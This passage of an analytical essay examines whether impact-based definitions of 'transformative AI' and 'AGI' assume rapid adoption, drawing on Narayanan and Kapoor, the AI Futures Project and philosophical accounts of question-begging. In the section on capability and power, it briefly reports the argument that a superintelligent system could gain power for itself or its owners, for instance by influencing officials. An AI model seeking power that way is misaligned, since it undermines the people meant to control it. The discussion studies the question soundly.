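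Requiring a system to be used everywhere is too strict. If it did the work of a hospital pharmacy for a year in forty hospitals, we would learn a good deal about how it would perform in hospitals that had not tried it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the gap between general ability and useful ability varies greatly from one field to another. If so, its success in pharmacies would be little evidence of how it would perform in courtrooms.

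A label that people can apply only afterwards may still be useful. Economists often identify a recession months after it began, but the term is still useful because the delay is short. The objection that impact-based definitions identify transformative AI too late is therefore stronger if AI spreads slowly. If AI takes decades to transform society, the label will come much too late to serve as a warning, but a delay of a couple of years hardly matters.

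In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further, saying that people may not know whether AGI has been built "even post facto", partly because the concept is so imprecise.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested the argument. Brockman announced an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman also said that people may eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and this part of his claim takes the form Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

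Experts did not agree on an answer either. Musser interviewed several for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived when models acquired language, years before Astra. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. There was no such dispute about whether the first atomic explosion had happened. The prediction that AGI would be unobservable has held up well so far. But we can't infer the size of Astra's effects from disagreement over the label, and three months is too short a time to find out.

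### The definition does not help anyone plan

Narayanan and Kapoor say that impact-based definitions give us no way "to anticipate the end result of the painfully slow process of diffusion". A business or a ministry wants to know what is coming, and it cannot learn that from a definition that refers to the outcome.

The critics argue that nobody can infer the outcome from the AI system alone. One reason is that workers move from tasks that AI automates to tasks that it cannot yet do. Another is that AI's effects will probably be uneven, so the sector that improves least will hold back growth in the whole economy. In science, they argue, the production of new findings is not the bottleneck, so making findings easier to produce would not speed up progress. They also argue that steam power alone could not have started the industrial revolution, because the Roman Empire had steam power and did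 not industrialize.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to two policies. The first is a proposed "Manhattan Project for AGI". They argue that a government running one could not know when it had reached the goal or how much more it had to spend. The second is American export controls on AI hardware, which even supporters expect to delay China by no more than a few months. That lead may be decisive if AI's effects arrive all at once, but if they take decades, it matters little compared with how well each country uses AI.

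This criticism is a little unfair to definitions, because no definition predicts anything by itself. To predict whether next winter's flu will become an epidemic, for example, a health ministry uses a model of how the disease spreads, not just the definition of "epidemic". Critics can fairly object that impact-based definitions draw attention to a distant outcome and offer nothing to measure before it occurs.

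Narayanan and Kapoor want to supply those measurements. The guide describes a plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for transformative effects in a particular field. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary for impact but not always sufficient. A forecaster who talks about "transformative AI" could use the same thresholds, so the system is compatible with the definition.

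### Capability and power

The remaining objection, from *AGI is not a milestone*, is that discussions of AGI and catastrophic risk often confuse capability with power. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as intrinsic to a system. Power is the ability to modify the environment, which depends on how people design the setting in which the system operates, and they can change that design.

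Narayanan and Kapoor think Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, confuses capability with power in his definition of "powerful AI", a term he uses instead of "AGI" to be more precise. Amodei first lists abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these as capabilities. Amodei then says that the system can take actions on the internet, give directions to people, order materials and direct experiments. They read this part as describing power that people would have given the system.

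When a definition of "powerful AI" lists both skills and permissions, forecasters can easily overlook the permissions. They may collect evidence that AI will soon have the skills and announce that powerful AI is close, without arguing that anyone will grant the permissions.

The two lists are less distinct than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Ordering laboratory materials well requires access to money as well as the skill to compare suppliers and notice when a quotation is wrong. Capability also depends partly on how a model is set up, so a claim about capability has to specify the set-up as well as the model. AGI Society reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Still, the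 adapter did not give Astra power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because it gave Astra no authority over anything outside the test.

The critics also use their separation of "intelligence" into capability and power to rebut the idea that superintelligence would make human labour superfluous (original essay, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people to keep control, and more and more human work to consist of exercising it.

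In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks a chart in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay captures the central disagreement. The chart shows two views of how rising capability might lead to a loss of control. On the superintelligence view, more capable models inevitably become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, so they look to institutions, incentives and regulation for safety.

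The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that intelligence is poorly defined and that power is what matters. The reply cites a half-joking paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define, since a long thin snake might count as bigger or smaller than a human depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both.

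That is a good answer to the complaint about defining intelligence, but it does not address the point about power, because a system can be very capable and still not be used. The group comes closer in another passage, where it argues that once AI companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. If so, power depends partly on capability, because a sufficiently capable system can help its owners gain power or gain it for itself.

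Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen these incentives. They say this has been the pattern from self-driving cars to AI assistants. They are right that capability does not logically imply power, so people can withhold power from a capable system. But this distinction is not evidence that companies and governments will do so under competitive pressure.

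### Do the critics accuse anyone of begging the question?

An argument begs the question when the other side could accept its premise only by already accepting its conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor never use the phrase in *AGI is not a milestone*, and no prominent writer on their side seems to have made the charge in those words. The closest is perhaps *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which divides the debate into sceptics and "transformationalists", who think AI will inevitably have a profound effect on society. It stresses the "strong argumentative burden" that transformationalists carry, which is a milder criticism than saying they assume their conclusion.

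The critics' objection can be reconstructed with an example. Suppose a forecaster has good evidence that by 2032 AI will be able to do most office work as well as people can. She calls such a system "transformative AI" and writes that, because transformative AI will arrive by 2032, society should prepare for upheaval in the early 2030s. Her evidence about capability supports that conclusion only if AI with these capabilities will be adopted widely and quickly enough to cause the upheaval. If her only support for that premise is the word "transformative", she has assumed what the slow-diffusion side denies.

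The argument would then be at fault, since nobody has to use the word that way. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, call advanced AI "transformative" without expecting a fast transition.

The essay's objection about capability and power is the closest to a charge that impact-based definitions assume rapid adoption. The objection is that people infer what a system will bring about from what it can do, without arguing for the step. The remark that a system's effects are still undecided on the day of its release supports this objection. The category error has nothing to do with speed, because even if every firm in the world adopted AI within a month, the resulting boom would still be a fact about the world rather than about the AI. The objections about hindsight and planning concern usefulness, and both become more serious the slower diffusion is. Anyone who presses them hard is therefore relying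 on slow diffusion, which the other side disputes.

Narayanan and Kapoor do say in the same essay that diffusion takes decades. That is an empirical claim, and even if it turned out to be false, the category-error objection would still apply to the definitions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say that the speed of diffusion supports their argument about jobs, whereas their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

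### Are the critics' own terms neutral?

People who expect rapid change can make a similar complaint about the critics. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of *AI 2027*'s authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk. In it, the two regard any notion of AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". They expect strong AGI, roughly AI that can do virtually everything people do, to be developed through a feedback loop with the real world rather than in a laboratory. They think this loop will limit how fast it can come.

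If the definition of "AGI" requires AI to have spread through workplaces, the claim that AGI will arrive slowly is true by definition. Someone who predicted that a laboratory would build AGI by 2030 would have misused the word, whatever the laboratory built. A reviewer on Jotwell read the original essay similarly, as saying that much more innovation and diffusion must happen before we can get to AGI.

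The charge is only partly right. AGI can be a joint property and still arrive quickly. Whether a book is a bestseller depends jointly on the book and its readers, and a book can become one in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be slow because they also claim that AI must learn many skills by doing real work, which takes a long time. Evidence could refute that claim, for example if a laboratory produced a system that picks up an unfamiliar job as quickly as a good new employee.

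The AI Futures Project sees no reason why future AI systems should not learn as efficiently as people, or more so. Self-driving cars needed two decades of feedback from the road, while teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group concludes that the long delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data. This disagreement is about machine learning, and both sides can state it without defining "AGI" in a way that assumes the answer.

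The danger is that critics could use the joint-property claim to dismiss evidence against the claim about learning. If a laboratory built the quick-learning system, a defender of the normal-technology view could say that it was not AGI yet because it was unproven in real organisations. The critics would then be using "AGI" the way the imaginary forecaster used "transformative".

A related complaint concerns the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting that AI will eventually automate many kinds of jobs, including most of the decisions that the head of Apple now makes. If so, the post argues, even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison, because people whose muscles were no longer needed could work with their brains, and it is unclear what they would turn to next. Even a change that takes fifty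 years can have very strange results. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. In the guide, they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that they kept "normal" to contrast their view with that of people who treat AI as exceptional. They also deny sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and say they only want us to treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. But those technologies took decades to spread, so choosing them as the comparison favours a slow forecast.

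### An "almost tautological" thesis

The guide reduces the normal-technology thesis to the core claim that a long causal chain runs from improvements in AI to effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers therefore see the thesis as "almost tautological", and they call it "a very weak claim".

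The claim that AI affects society only through its use is too weak to support a prediction that adoption will take decades, because it is equally true whether use spreads in two years or in fifty. For that prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate evidence about what slows adoption. Yet they also say that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes to the normal-technology thesis. By that standard, *AI 2027* almost fits the thesis, since its scenario also depends on adoption, mainly by AI companies, governments and the military.

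Hardly anyone would deny that AI's effects begin with deployment if "deployment" includes a company using an unreleased model for its own research. If the term excludes such use, *AI 2027* contradicts the claim, because it predicts that the decisive acceleration will take place inside AI companies before the public has the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is one they gave readers of the original essay, that its unusual goal was "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They also said that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. The guide adds that two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems tautological to the people who hold it. What seems obvious to an executive in charge of a company's AI strategy may be what a researcher who expects superintelligence rejects, which would make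 it worth stating.

This explains why Narayanan and Kapoor state the thesis, but it isn't a reason to believe it. A prescription also cannot turn out false the way a forecast can. The view has to rule something out to be more than an attitude, and they do say what would count against it.

The clearest case is in the joint statement, which says the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if strong AGI is "developed and deployed in the next decade". This largely answers the worry that the critics could redefine AGI to escape refutation, because the statement describes strong AGI by what it can do. However, someone could still retreat to "no longer useful", which is a softer verdict than "failed". The condition also requires deployment, so if a company built such a system in 2031 and regulators kept it out of use until 2040, the condition would not be met, even though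 building it would have refuted the claim that strong AGI cannot come from a laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also made narrower predictions. The guide repeats two from the original essay, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests can test the first directly. But both predictions are about the limits of capability. If AI beat the best teams of forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about what machines can do, but that would not affect their claim about the speed of adoption. In the joint statement they also make the bold prediction that for at least the next fifty years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI, though this will take a long time to check.

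The useful evidence about the speed of adoption would come from the capability thresholds that the critics want to monitor. They accept that crossing these thresholds would test their claims about non-technological barriers much more severely. Suppose agents reliably met the threshold for automating insurance claims. If insurers still took fifteen years to reorganise, that would support the slow-diffusion view. The view would be hard to defend if most insurers reorganised in two years and the same thing happened in other regulated industries.

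Many people who expect rapid adoption also discount current evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports their argument that today's productivity figures are uninformative about systems that could solve their own deployment problems. People who hold this view can see years of slow adoption without changing their minds, much as Narayanan and Kapoor can see a technical breakthrough without changing theirs.

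The two camps also have similar near-term expectations. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In their joint statement, both sides expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so the most decisive evidence for either view may not arrive until the 2030s.

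## When does a definition beg the question?

Begging the question is a fault in arguments, not in definitions by themselves. If the imaginary forecaster who predicted upheaval in the early 2030s made a mistake, it was in moving from "AI will be able to do most office work" to "society should prepare for upheaval". The term "transformative AI" made that step hard to see. Whether impact-based definitions assume rapid adoption therefore depends on the arguments people make with them.

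### Valid arguments that give no support

In an example that textbooks still use, the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately imagined someone arguing that unbounded freedom of speech must benefit the state because it is highly conducive to the community's interests that individuals can express their sentiments without limit. The premise repeats the conclusion in other words. Walton (2006) points out in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question* that such an argument is deductively valid, since "A" follows from "A". But it lacks what Walton calls a probative function, because it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it. The same failure can occur when the premise and the conclusion are different claims, if the doubter could accept the premise only by relying on the conclusion.

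The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example closer to the dispute about AI. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder assumes the answer to the disputed question. "Transformative" can be used the same way. Everyone agrees that transformative AI transforms society, but people disagree about which systems, if any, are transformative.

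It is harder to say exactly when a premise has enough support of its own. On one common account, an argument begs the question if nobody in the discussion would accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion. *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* (2013), a paper about free will, objects that this turns a question about evidence into one about psychology. It proposes instead that the person making the argument begs the question if she has no reason to accept the premise apart from already accepting the conclusion. A reason that makes the premise plausible is enough, even if it isn't decisive.

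On Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's 1999 account, as Ritola (2009) reports it in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, the same argument can beg the question when one person uses it and not when another does. The account separates an argument, which is only a set of premises and a conclusion, from a person's use of it. The use begs the question if the person's belief in the premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the reasons for believing it. Ritola uses the example that Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor. If the speaker learned about Jones from the municipal registers, the argument is fine. But if he guessed from Jones's appearance that Jones was a bachelor, inferred that Jones had never married, and later forgot the guess, he reasons in a circle when he offers "Jones has never married" as evidence. Ritola thinks we also need an objective account, because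 some premises cannot support some conclusions whoever offers them.

Two forecasters could therefore publish the same argument about transformative AI, and only one might beg the question. The first has studied how quickly firms reorganised around earlier software and so has grounds for expecting AI to spread fast, while the second has no support for that expectation beyond the word "transformative". The 2013 paper borrows the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's remark that a numbered list of propositions is a "bookkeeping device", which stands in for a full argument that includes the defence of each premise. It adds that critics should make an honest effort to find such a defence themselves before complaining that there is none.

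### What a definition can establish

A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning without claiming that anyone has used it that way before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain that raimexes are rational, but we have not learned whether any exist.

Logicians require such a definition to be conservative, meaning that it should not let us establish essentially new claims. Let L be a language before someone adds the new term, and L⁺ the same language with the term and its definition. Any sentence of L that is provable in L⁺ must already be provable in L. For example, the sentence "Most offices will have reorganised around AI by 2040" does not contain the word "transformative", so anyone who can support it with the help of a definition of "transformative AI" must be able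 to support it without that definition. If they can't, they have relied on some further claim about offices.

The traditional account of definitions also requires that the new term be eliminable, so that every sentence containing it is equivalent to some sentence without it. We can therefore test an argument by replacing "transformative AI" with its definition throughout and checking whether each premise still looks as secure as before. The test works less well when the definition is vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that it is "far from obvious" what it would mean for advances in AI to precipitate change comparable to the industrial revolution, so the resulting sentence may be vague too. Even so, it will usually be clear whether the sentence predicts that something will happen.

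It also matters whether a writer uses the term as a description or as a name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical logic allows a description such as "is a raimex" to be defined without proof that anything fits it, but defining a name requires proof that exactly one thing does. Karnofsky's wording, "potential future AI" that precipitates a transition, does not imply that such AI will ever exist. Phrases like "when transformative AI arrives" work more like a name, since they presuppose that it will arrive and that its arrival will be a single event. The definition supports neither assumption and does not specify a date.

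Philosophers had a similar dispute over a definition in the debate about free will. Van Inwagen argued that if the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, we could never have acted otherwise. One of his premises was that nobody could have rendered a law of nature false, and he defined the phrase "could have rendered false". David Lewis replied in 1981 that, under this definition, the premise means only that nobody could have done what the past and the laws had ruled out. He found it "uninstructive" to learn that people who believe in both free will and determinism must deny this premise. Van Inwagen was free to define the phrase as he liked, but under that definition his opponents had no reason to grant the premise. The 2013 paper defends van Inwagen's side in the right way, by looking for a reason independent of the conclusion about free will to accept the underlying principle.

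### The argument in four steps

The forecaster's argument has the following general form.

1. AI that can do X will exist by year Y.
2. Such AI is transformative AI.
3. Transformative AI transforms society.
4. So society will be transformed soon after Y.

X might be most office work, and Y might be 2032. Premise 1 is a forecast about capability, so it clearly needs evidence. Premise 2 looks like a matter of classification and premise 3 looks like a truism, so a reader may conclude that the argument is as strong as the evidence for premise 1. Whether that is right depends on what "transformative" means in each premise.

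The word "transformative" may change its meaning between premises 2 and 3, which would make the argument an equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the stock example of concluding that death is happiness because each is "the end of life", where "end" means finish for death and purpose for happiness. Similarly, premise 2 may be true if "transformative" means that AI would transform society if people deployed it widely, and premise 3 is certainly true if it means that AI actually transforms society. But the two premises are then about different properties, so the conclusion does not follow.

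This mistake is easy to make. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* first quotes Karnofsky's rough definition, AI that "precipitates" a transition. It then says that the term refers to the effects AI "would have", and goes on to quote the detailed definition, which begins with AI systems "capable of" doing the work of human scientists. These phrases describe a realised effect, a conditional effect and a capability, respectively. The entry commits no fallacy, because it draws no conclusion from these definitions, but a writer who relied on it could use one meaning in premise 2 and another in premise 3.

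Suppose instead that the forecaster uses a realised-effect definition throughout. Premise 2 then means "AI that can do X will set off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution", and premise 3 becomes the tautology that AI which transforms society transforms society. The argument no longer equivocates, but premise 2 is now a large prediction about the world. It contains the linking premise that AI with certain capabilities will be adopted widely and quickly enough to have certain effects. The slow-diffusion side disputes this. If the forecaster's only support for premise 2 is that she calls such AI "transformative", she has begged the question.

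She might point to a long run of benchmark records, which do support premise 1. But we would expect the same records if AI took forty years to spread. *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* suggests a stricter standard for readers who find its main account too lenient, under which a reason for a premise must also count against the rival possibility. The philosopher G. E. Moore held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. His seeing them is some reason to believe they exist, but it doesn't count against the sceptic's suggestion that he is a brain in a vat. Similarly, benchmark records support premise 1 but don't count against slow diffusion. Evidence that firms reorganise within two years of getting a capable system would count against slow diffusion.

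With a conditional-effect definition, the problem is in premise 3. Premise 2 becomes the claim that AI that can do X would bring about the transition if people deployed it widely. Many advocates of slow diffusion could accept that, given a definition of "widely" and a stated period for people to adapt. But premise 3 becomes the claim that any AI that would transform society if widely deployed does transform society. That is like saying a drug has cured a disease because it would do so if patients took it. The forecaster still needs a premise that people will deploy the AI widely.

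The table sets out the three versions.

| Meaning of "transformative" | What premise 2 says | What premise 3 says | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional in premise 2, realised in premise 3 | Such AI would transform society if widely deployed | AI that transforms society transforms society | The premises are about different properties |
| Realised in both | Such AI will transform society | AI that transforms society transforms society | Premise 2 contains the disputed prediction |
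| Conditional in both | Such AI would transform society if widely deployed | AI that would transform society if widely deployed does transform it | Premise 3 is false unless wide deployment follows |

The realised-effect definition conceals more because it looks like a classification but includes predictions that people will deploy the AI, that its use will spread far enough, and that the effects will be as large as claimed. A conditional-effect definition leaves the first two predictions out of premise 2, and its "if" clause prompts an attentive reader to ask about them. But writers tend to drop the "if" after the first page, shortening "AI that would be transformative if deployed" to "transformative AI", and premise 3 then sounds like a truism again.

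### Where "soon" comes from

None of the premises supports the word "soon" in the conclusion. Premise 1 gives a date, but only for the capability. Even if premises 2 and 3 are true in the realised sense, it follows only that society will be transformed at some point. If Y is 2032, the transformation could still come in 2090.

The gap matters because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the argument without "soon". They expect AI to transform society at least as much as electricity did, but over decades. If the forecaster's threshold is no higher than that, they disagree with her only about "soon", which her premises do not support. She could fill the gap with an explicit premise, for example that firms will have reorganised around AI within five years of its being able to do X. An opponent could then ask for evidence about the five years.

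A definition can also build in "soon" by specifying speed, and at least one influential text does something like this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with defining transformative AI as systems that precipitate a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, "but occurring over a much shorter time period". Karnofsky's rough 2016 definition has no such clause. Under the white paper's version, AI that changed the world as much as the steam engine did, and just as slowly, would not be transformative.

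Anyone may define the term that way, but doing so makes premise 2 harder to defend, because the forecaster must now show that AI that can do X will cause a fast transition. Even then, she cannot conclude that the transition will start soon after Y, because the clause limits only how long the transition lasts. Firms could leave their offices much as they are for twenty years and then rebuild them in five.

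### How an adoption lag changes a forecast

The choice of definition affects a forecast. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2046, and its effect follows after a fixed lag. Ten of those twenty years are 2036 or earlier, so the chance of having the capability by 2036 is 50%.

With a three-year lag, the effect happens by 2036 only if the capability arrives by 2033. Seven of the twenty years are early enough, so the chance is 35%. With an eight-year lag, only 2027 and 2028 are early enough, so the chance is 10%. With a thirty-year lag, it is zero. For any whole number of years *L* from zero to ten, the chance is (10 − *L*)/20, so each extra year of lag lowers it by five percentage points.

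| Lag | Chance of the capability by 2036 | Chance of the realised effect by 2036 | Year by which the effect reaches a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 2036 |
| 3 years | 50% | 35% | 2039 |
| 8 years | 50% | 10% | 2044 |
| 30 years | 50% | 0% | 2066 |

The fixed lag is a simplification. A system that arrived in 2045 might spread faster than one that arrived in 2027, because firms would have had longer to practise with AI.

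Under a realised-effect definition, slow diffusion therefore means a later arrival date. Someone who expects a thirty-year lag can consistently use Karnofsky's rough definition and forecast no chance of transformative AI by 2036, which counts against the charge that the definition itself assumes rapid adoption. The assumption enters if someone publishes the 50% figure, which is about capability, as the chance of "transformative AI by 2036". A reader who takes this as a forecast of realised effects will overestimate the chance of those effects by 2036 by 15 percentage points if the lag is three years, 40 if it is eight, and 50 if it is thirty.

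A correctly labelled forecast of the realised effect can still hide when the forecaster expects the capability to arrive. Suppose Mira accepts the figures above and expects an eight-year lag, while Tom thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2035 to 2054 and expects firms to adopt it at once. Both then think the effect is equally likely to come in any year from 2035 to 2054, so they give the same probability of transformative AI in the realised sense by any date. But Mira thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will be able to do most office work by 2030, and Tom thinks there is none. If such a system appeared in 2028, it would fit Mira's forecast of the capability and refute Tom's.

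Averaging over adoption lags makes this worse. A forecaster who gave equal weight to lags of three, eight and thirty years would report a 15% chance of the effect by 2036. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that she was unsure about adoption, or whether she had considered it at all. A forecast based on a conditional-effect definition has the opposite limitation. If wide deployment of the capability would cause the effect, the forecast is 50% whatever the lag, so readers learn when the capability may arrive but not when offices will change.

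### Can a term mislead without implying anything?

Critics of impact-based definitions can also make the weaker charge that the word "transformative" may lead readers to expect rapid change, even if no argument depends on it. The philosopher Charles Stevenson described a similar effect in 1938 and called it persuasive definition. Such a definition gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning "without substantially changing its emotive meaning" (Stevenson, quoted in Aberdein 1997, *Persuasive Definition*).

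*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, recounts one of Stevenson's examples, in which two people discuss a mutual friend. One lists the friend's deficiencies in education, conversation and literary references. The other might reply by redefining "culture" as originality. Macagno and Walton (2008) explain in *Persuasive Definitions* that this redefinition allows an original but illiterate person to count as cultured. The word keeps its flattering associations, which now apply to the friend.

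Stevenson was writing mainly about ethics, but Aberdein shows that the idea of persuasive definition applies more widely. He draws on Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense, which affects whether a sentence is true, and its tone, which does not. A persuasive definition changes the sense and relies on the tone staying the same. "Transformative" suggests large changes that are under way or soon will be. If a writer defines "transformative AI" as AI that can do certain tasks at a certain cost, readers may still take the term to suggest such changes. That suggestion is not a stated premise of the argument, so the substitution test cannot detect it, although replacing the term would remove the tone.

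Aberdein notes that it is much easier to make a persuasive definition than to rebut one, and that if people could make the accusation of persuasive definition indiscriminately, it would discredit reasonable arguments too. He considers some persuasive definitions legitimate. Gandhi, for example, is supposed to have defined victory as counting only if the defeated do not hate the victor, and few people would feel deceived by that. Aberdein's test is whether the speaker makes clear which theory the new definition comes from and justifies using it. If a later argument depends on the definition, the speaker should also explain why they gave the new sense to the disputed word instead of inventing a new word.

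Karnofsky's rough definition does well on this test, because AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution really is transformative. The jobs-and-wages clause of his detailed definition is more doubtful, since it calls AI "transformative" for its capabilities, whatever its effects. He used the same name because he expected such AI to meet the rough definition too. Repeating the label and the forecast without that reason is harder to justify. "Prepotent AI" is less of a problem because few readers know the word "prepotent", so they bring fewer expectations to it.

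There is little evidence about how readers respond, and it does not clearly favour the critics. Muehlhauser reported that readers who misunderstood had pictured too small a change. This report was based on the organisation's own experience rather than a survey, and it concerned the size of the change, not its speed. An experiment could settle the matter by giving two groups the same capability forecast, one labelled "transformative AI" and one with the tasks spelled out, and asking both when they expect their own jobs to change.

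The same objection applies to the critics' label, because "normal" sounds reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor explain their usage in the first lines of their essay, which satisfies Aberdein's test for its readers, but people who hear only the title miss the explanation.

Macagno and Walton treat persuasive definitions as implicit arguments. The speaker classifies something, then appeals to the values people attach to that class to influence a decision. For example, a minister may want an emergency plan if told that AI is "transformative", but may leave AI to the existing regulators if told that it is "normal".

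## Does enough capability guarantee rapid adoption?

A forecaster who predicts upheaval in the early 2030s can avoid begging the question if she has independent reasons to expect AI with certain capabilities to spread widely and quickly. She can then state that expectation as a premise and defend it. One common argument for the premise is that a sufficiently capable system would substitute for a worker, and firms already know how to take on workers. Another is that cautious institutions don't control the pace of adoption, because bolder users go ahead without them.

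### AI as a substitute worker

The substitute-worker argument depends on a much stronger capability than drafting contracts and reconciling accounts. The November 2025 joint statement in Asterisk calls this capability "strong AGI" and describes it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. They can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

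Both sides of the joint statement expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists. They think industries will hand over tasks as they come to trust AI and build the interfaces and workflows it needs, and that people whose tasks disappear will usually move to other tasks. They also expect that when AI automates part of a process, such as AI research, another part will become the bottleneck.

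Strong AGI might remove many of these limits. It would adapt to new tasks better than people, so displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move to, and less of the work would have to wait for people. It could also fit itself into a firm by reading the files, finding out which approvals a payment needs, asking the accounts manager about an odd exception and writing its own connection to the old payroll software. It might also redesign the workplace, which an electric motor could not do.

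The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Byrnes argues that AGI could do whatever they do to fit in. Patel thinks AI workers would be even easier to take on than people, because they could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what its other AI workers had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm that had vetted one AI worker could run more copies of it.

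The comparison with immigrants suggests that unfamiliarity with a firm is a small obstacle for a capable newcomer, but it also shows that legal obstacles remain. An excellent foreign-trained doctor may still spend years getting a licence. Once she has it, she can sign prescriptions and answer in court for her mistakes. An AI system can't do either in its own right, so a person or company has to take responsibility for its work.

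Immigrants also arrive in small numbers compared with the existing workforce. AI workers could be far more numerous, but only if there were enough computers to run them. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of Anthropic said that a data centre takes a year or two to build. He estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing that year, a figure that roughly triples annually. That growth is very fast, but it still limits how many AI workers can run. If firms wanted more, the price would rise, and they would keep people in the jobs where AI no longer saved money.

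In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that things "would not be normal at all" if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. Because that condition includes deployment, they have conceded only that such systems would have dramatic effects if people used them. They can still reject the linking premise, that people would start using such systems soon after a laboratory built them.

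They also doubt that a laboratory could build such a system alone, because they think it would have to learn from slow real-world feedback. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives some reasons. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so a model can't learn it by reading. Developers may have to repeat the learning process in each sector and, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Privacy concerns also limit how much data organisations will share.

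Patel gives a good example of this kind of knowledge. A biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task, and that people are valuable because they learn such things as they work.

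If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about feedback, the forecaster's mistake is her date for the capability rather than her linking premise. AI would become this capable only after years of work in hospitals, banks and ministries. Much of the diffusion would already have happened by then, so the remaining lag could be short. Patel's view is partly similar. He thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and he expects it to improve mainly through experience in real jobs after that.

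Amodei doubts that AI needs this ability to transform the economy. He points to coding, where he rarely hears complaints that a model hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel suggested that coding is a special case, because the codebase serves as a written memory that other jobs lack. Amodei answered that a model can read the codebase and pick up what a new engineer might take six months to learn. But this works only where the knowledge is written down. For example, only a sales manager may know why an old customer gets a discount, and a model can't learn the reason until someone lets it ask the manager.

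### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In his essay, Patel calls diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He means that people blame slow adoption for AI's modest economic value outside coding because they don't want to admit how much the models still can't do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argues that if models were like human workers, companies would be willing to spend trillions on them.

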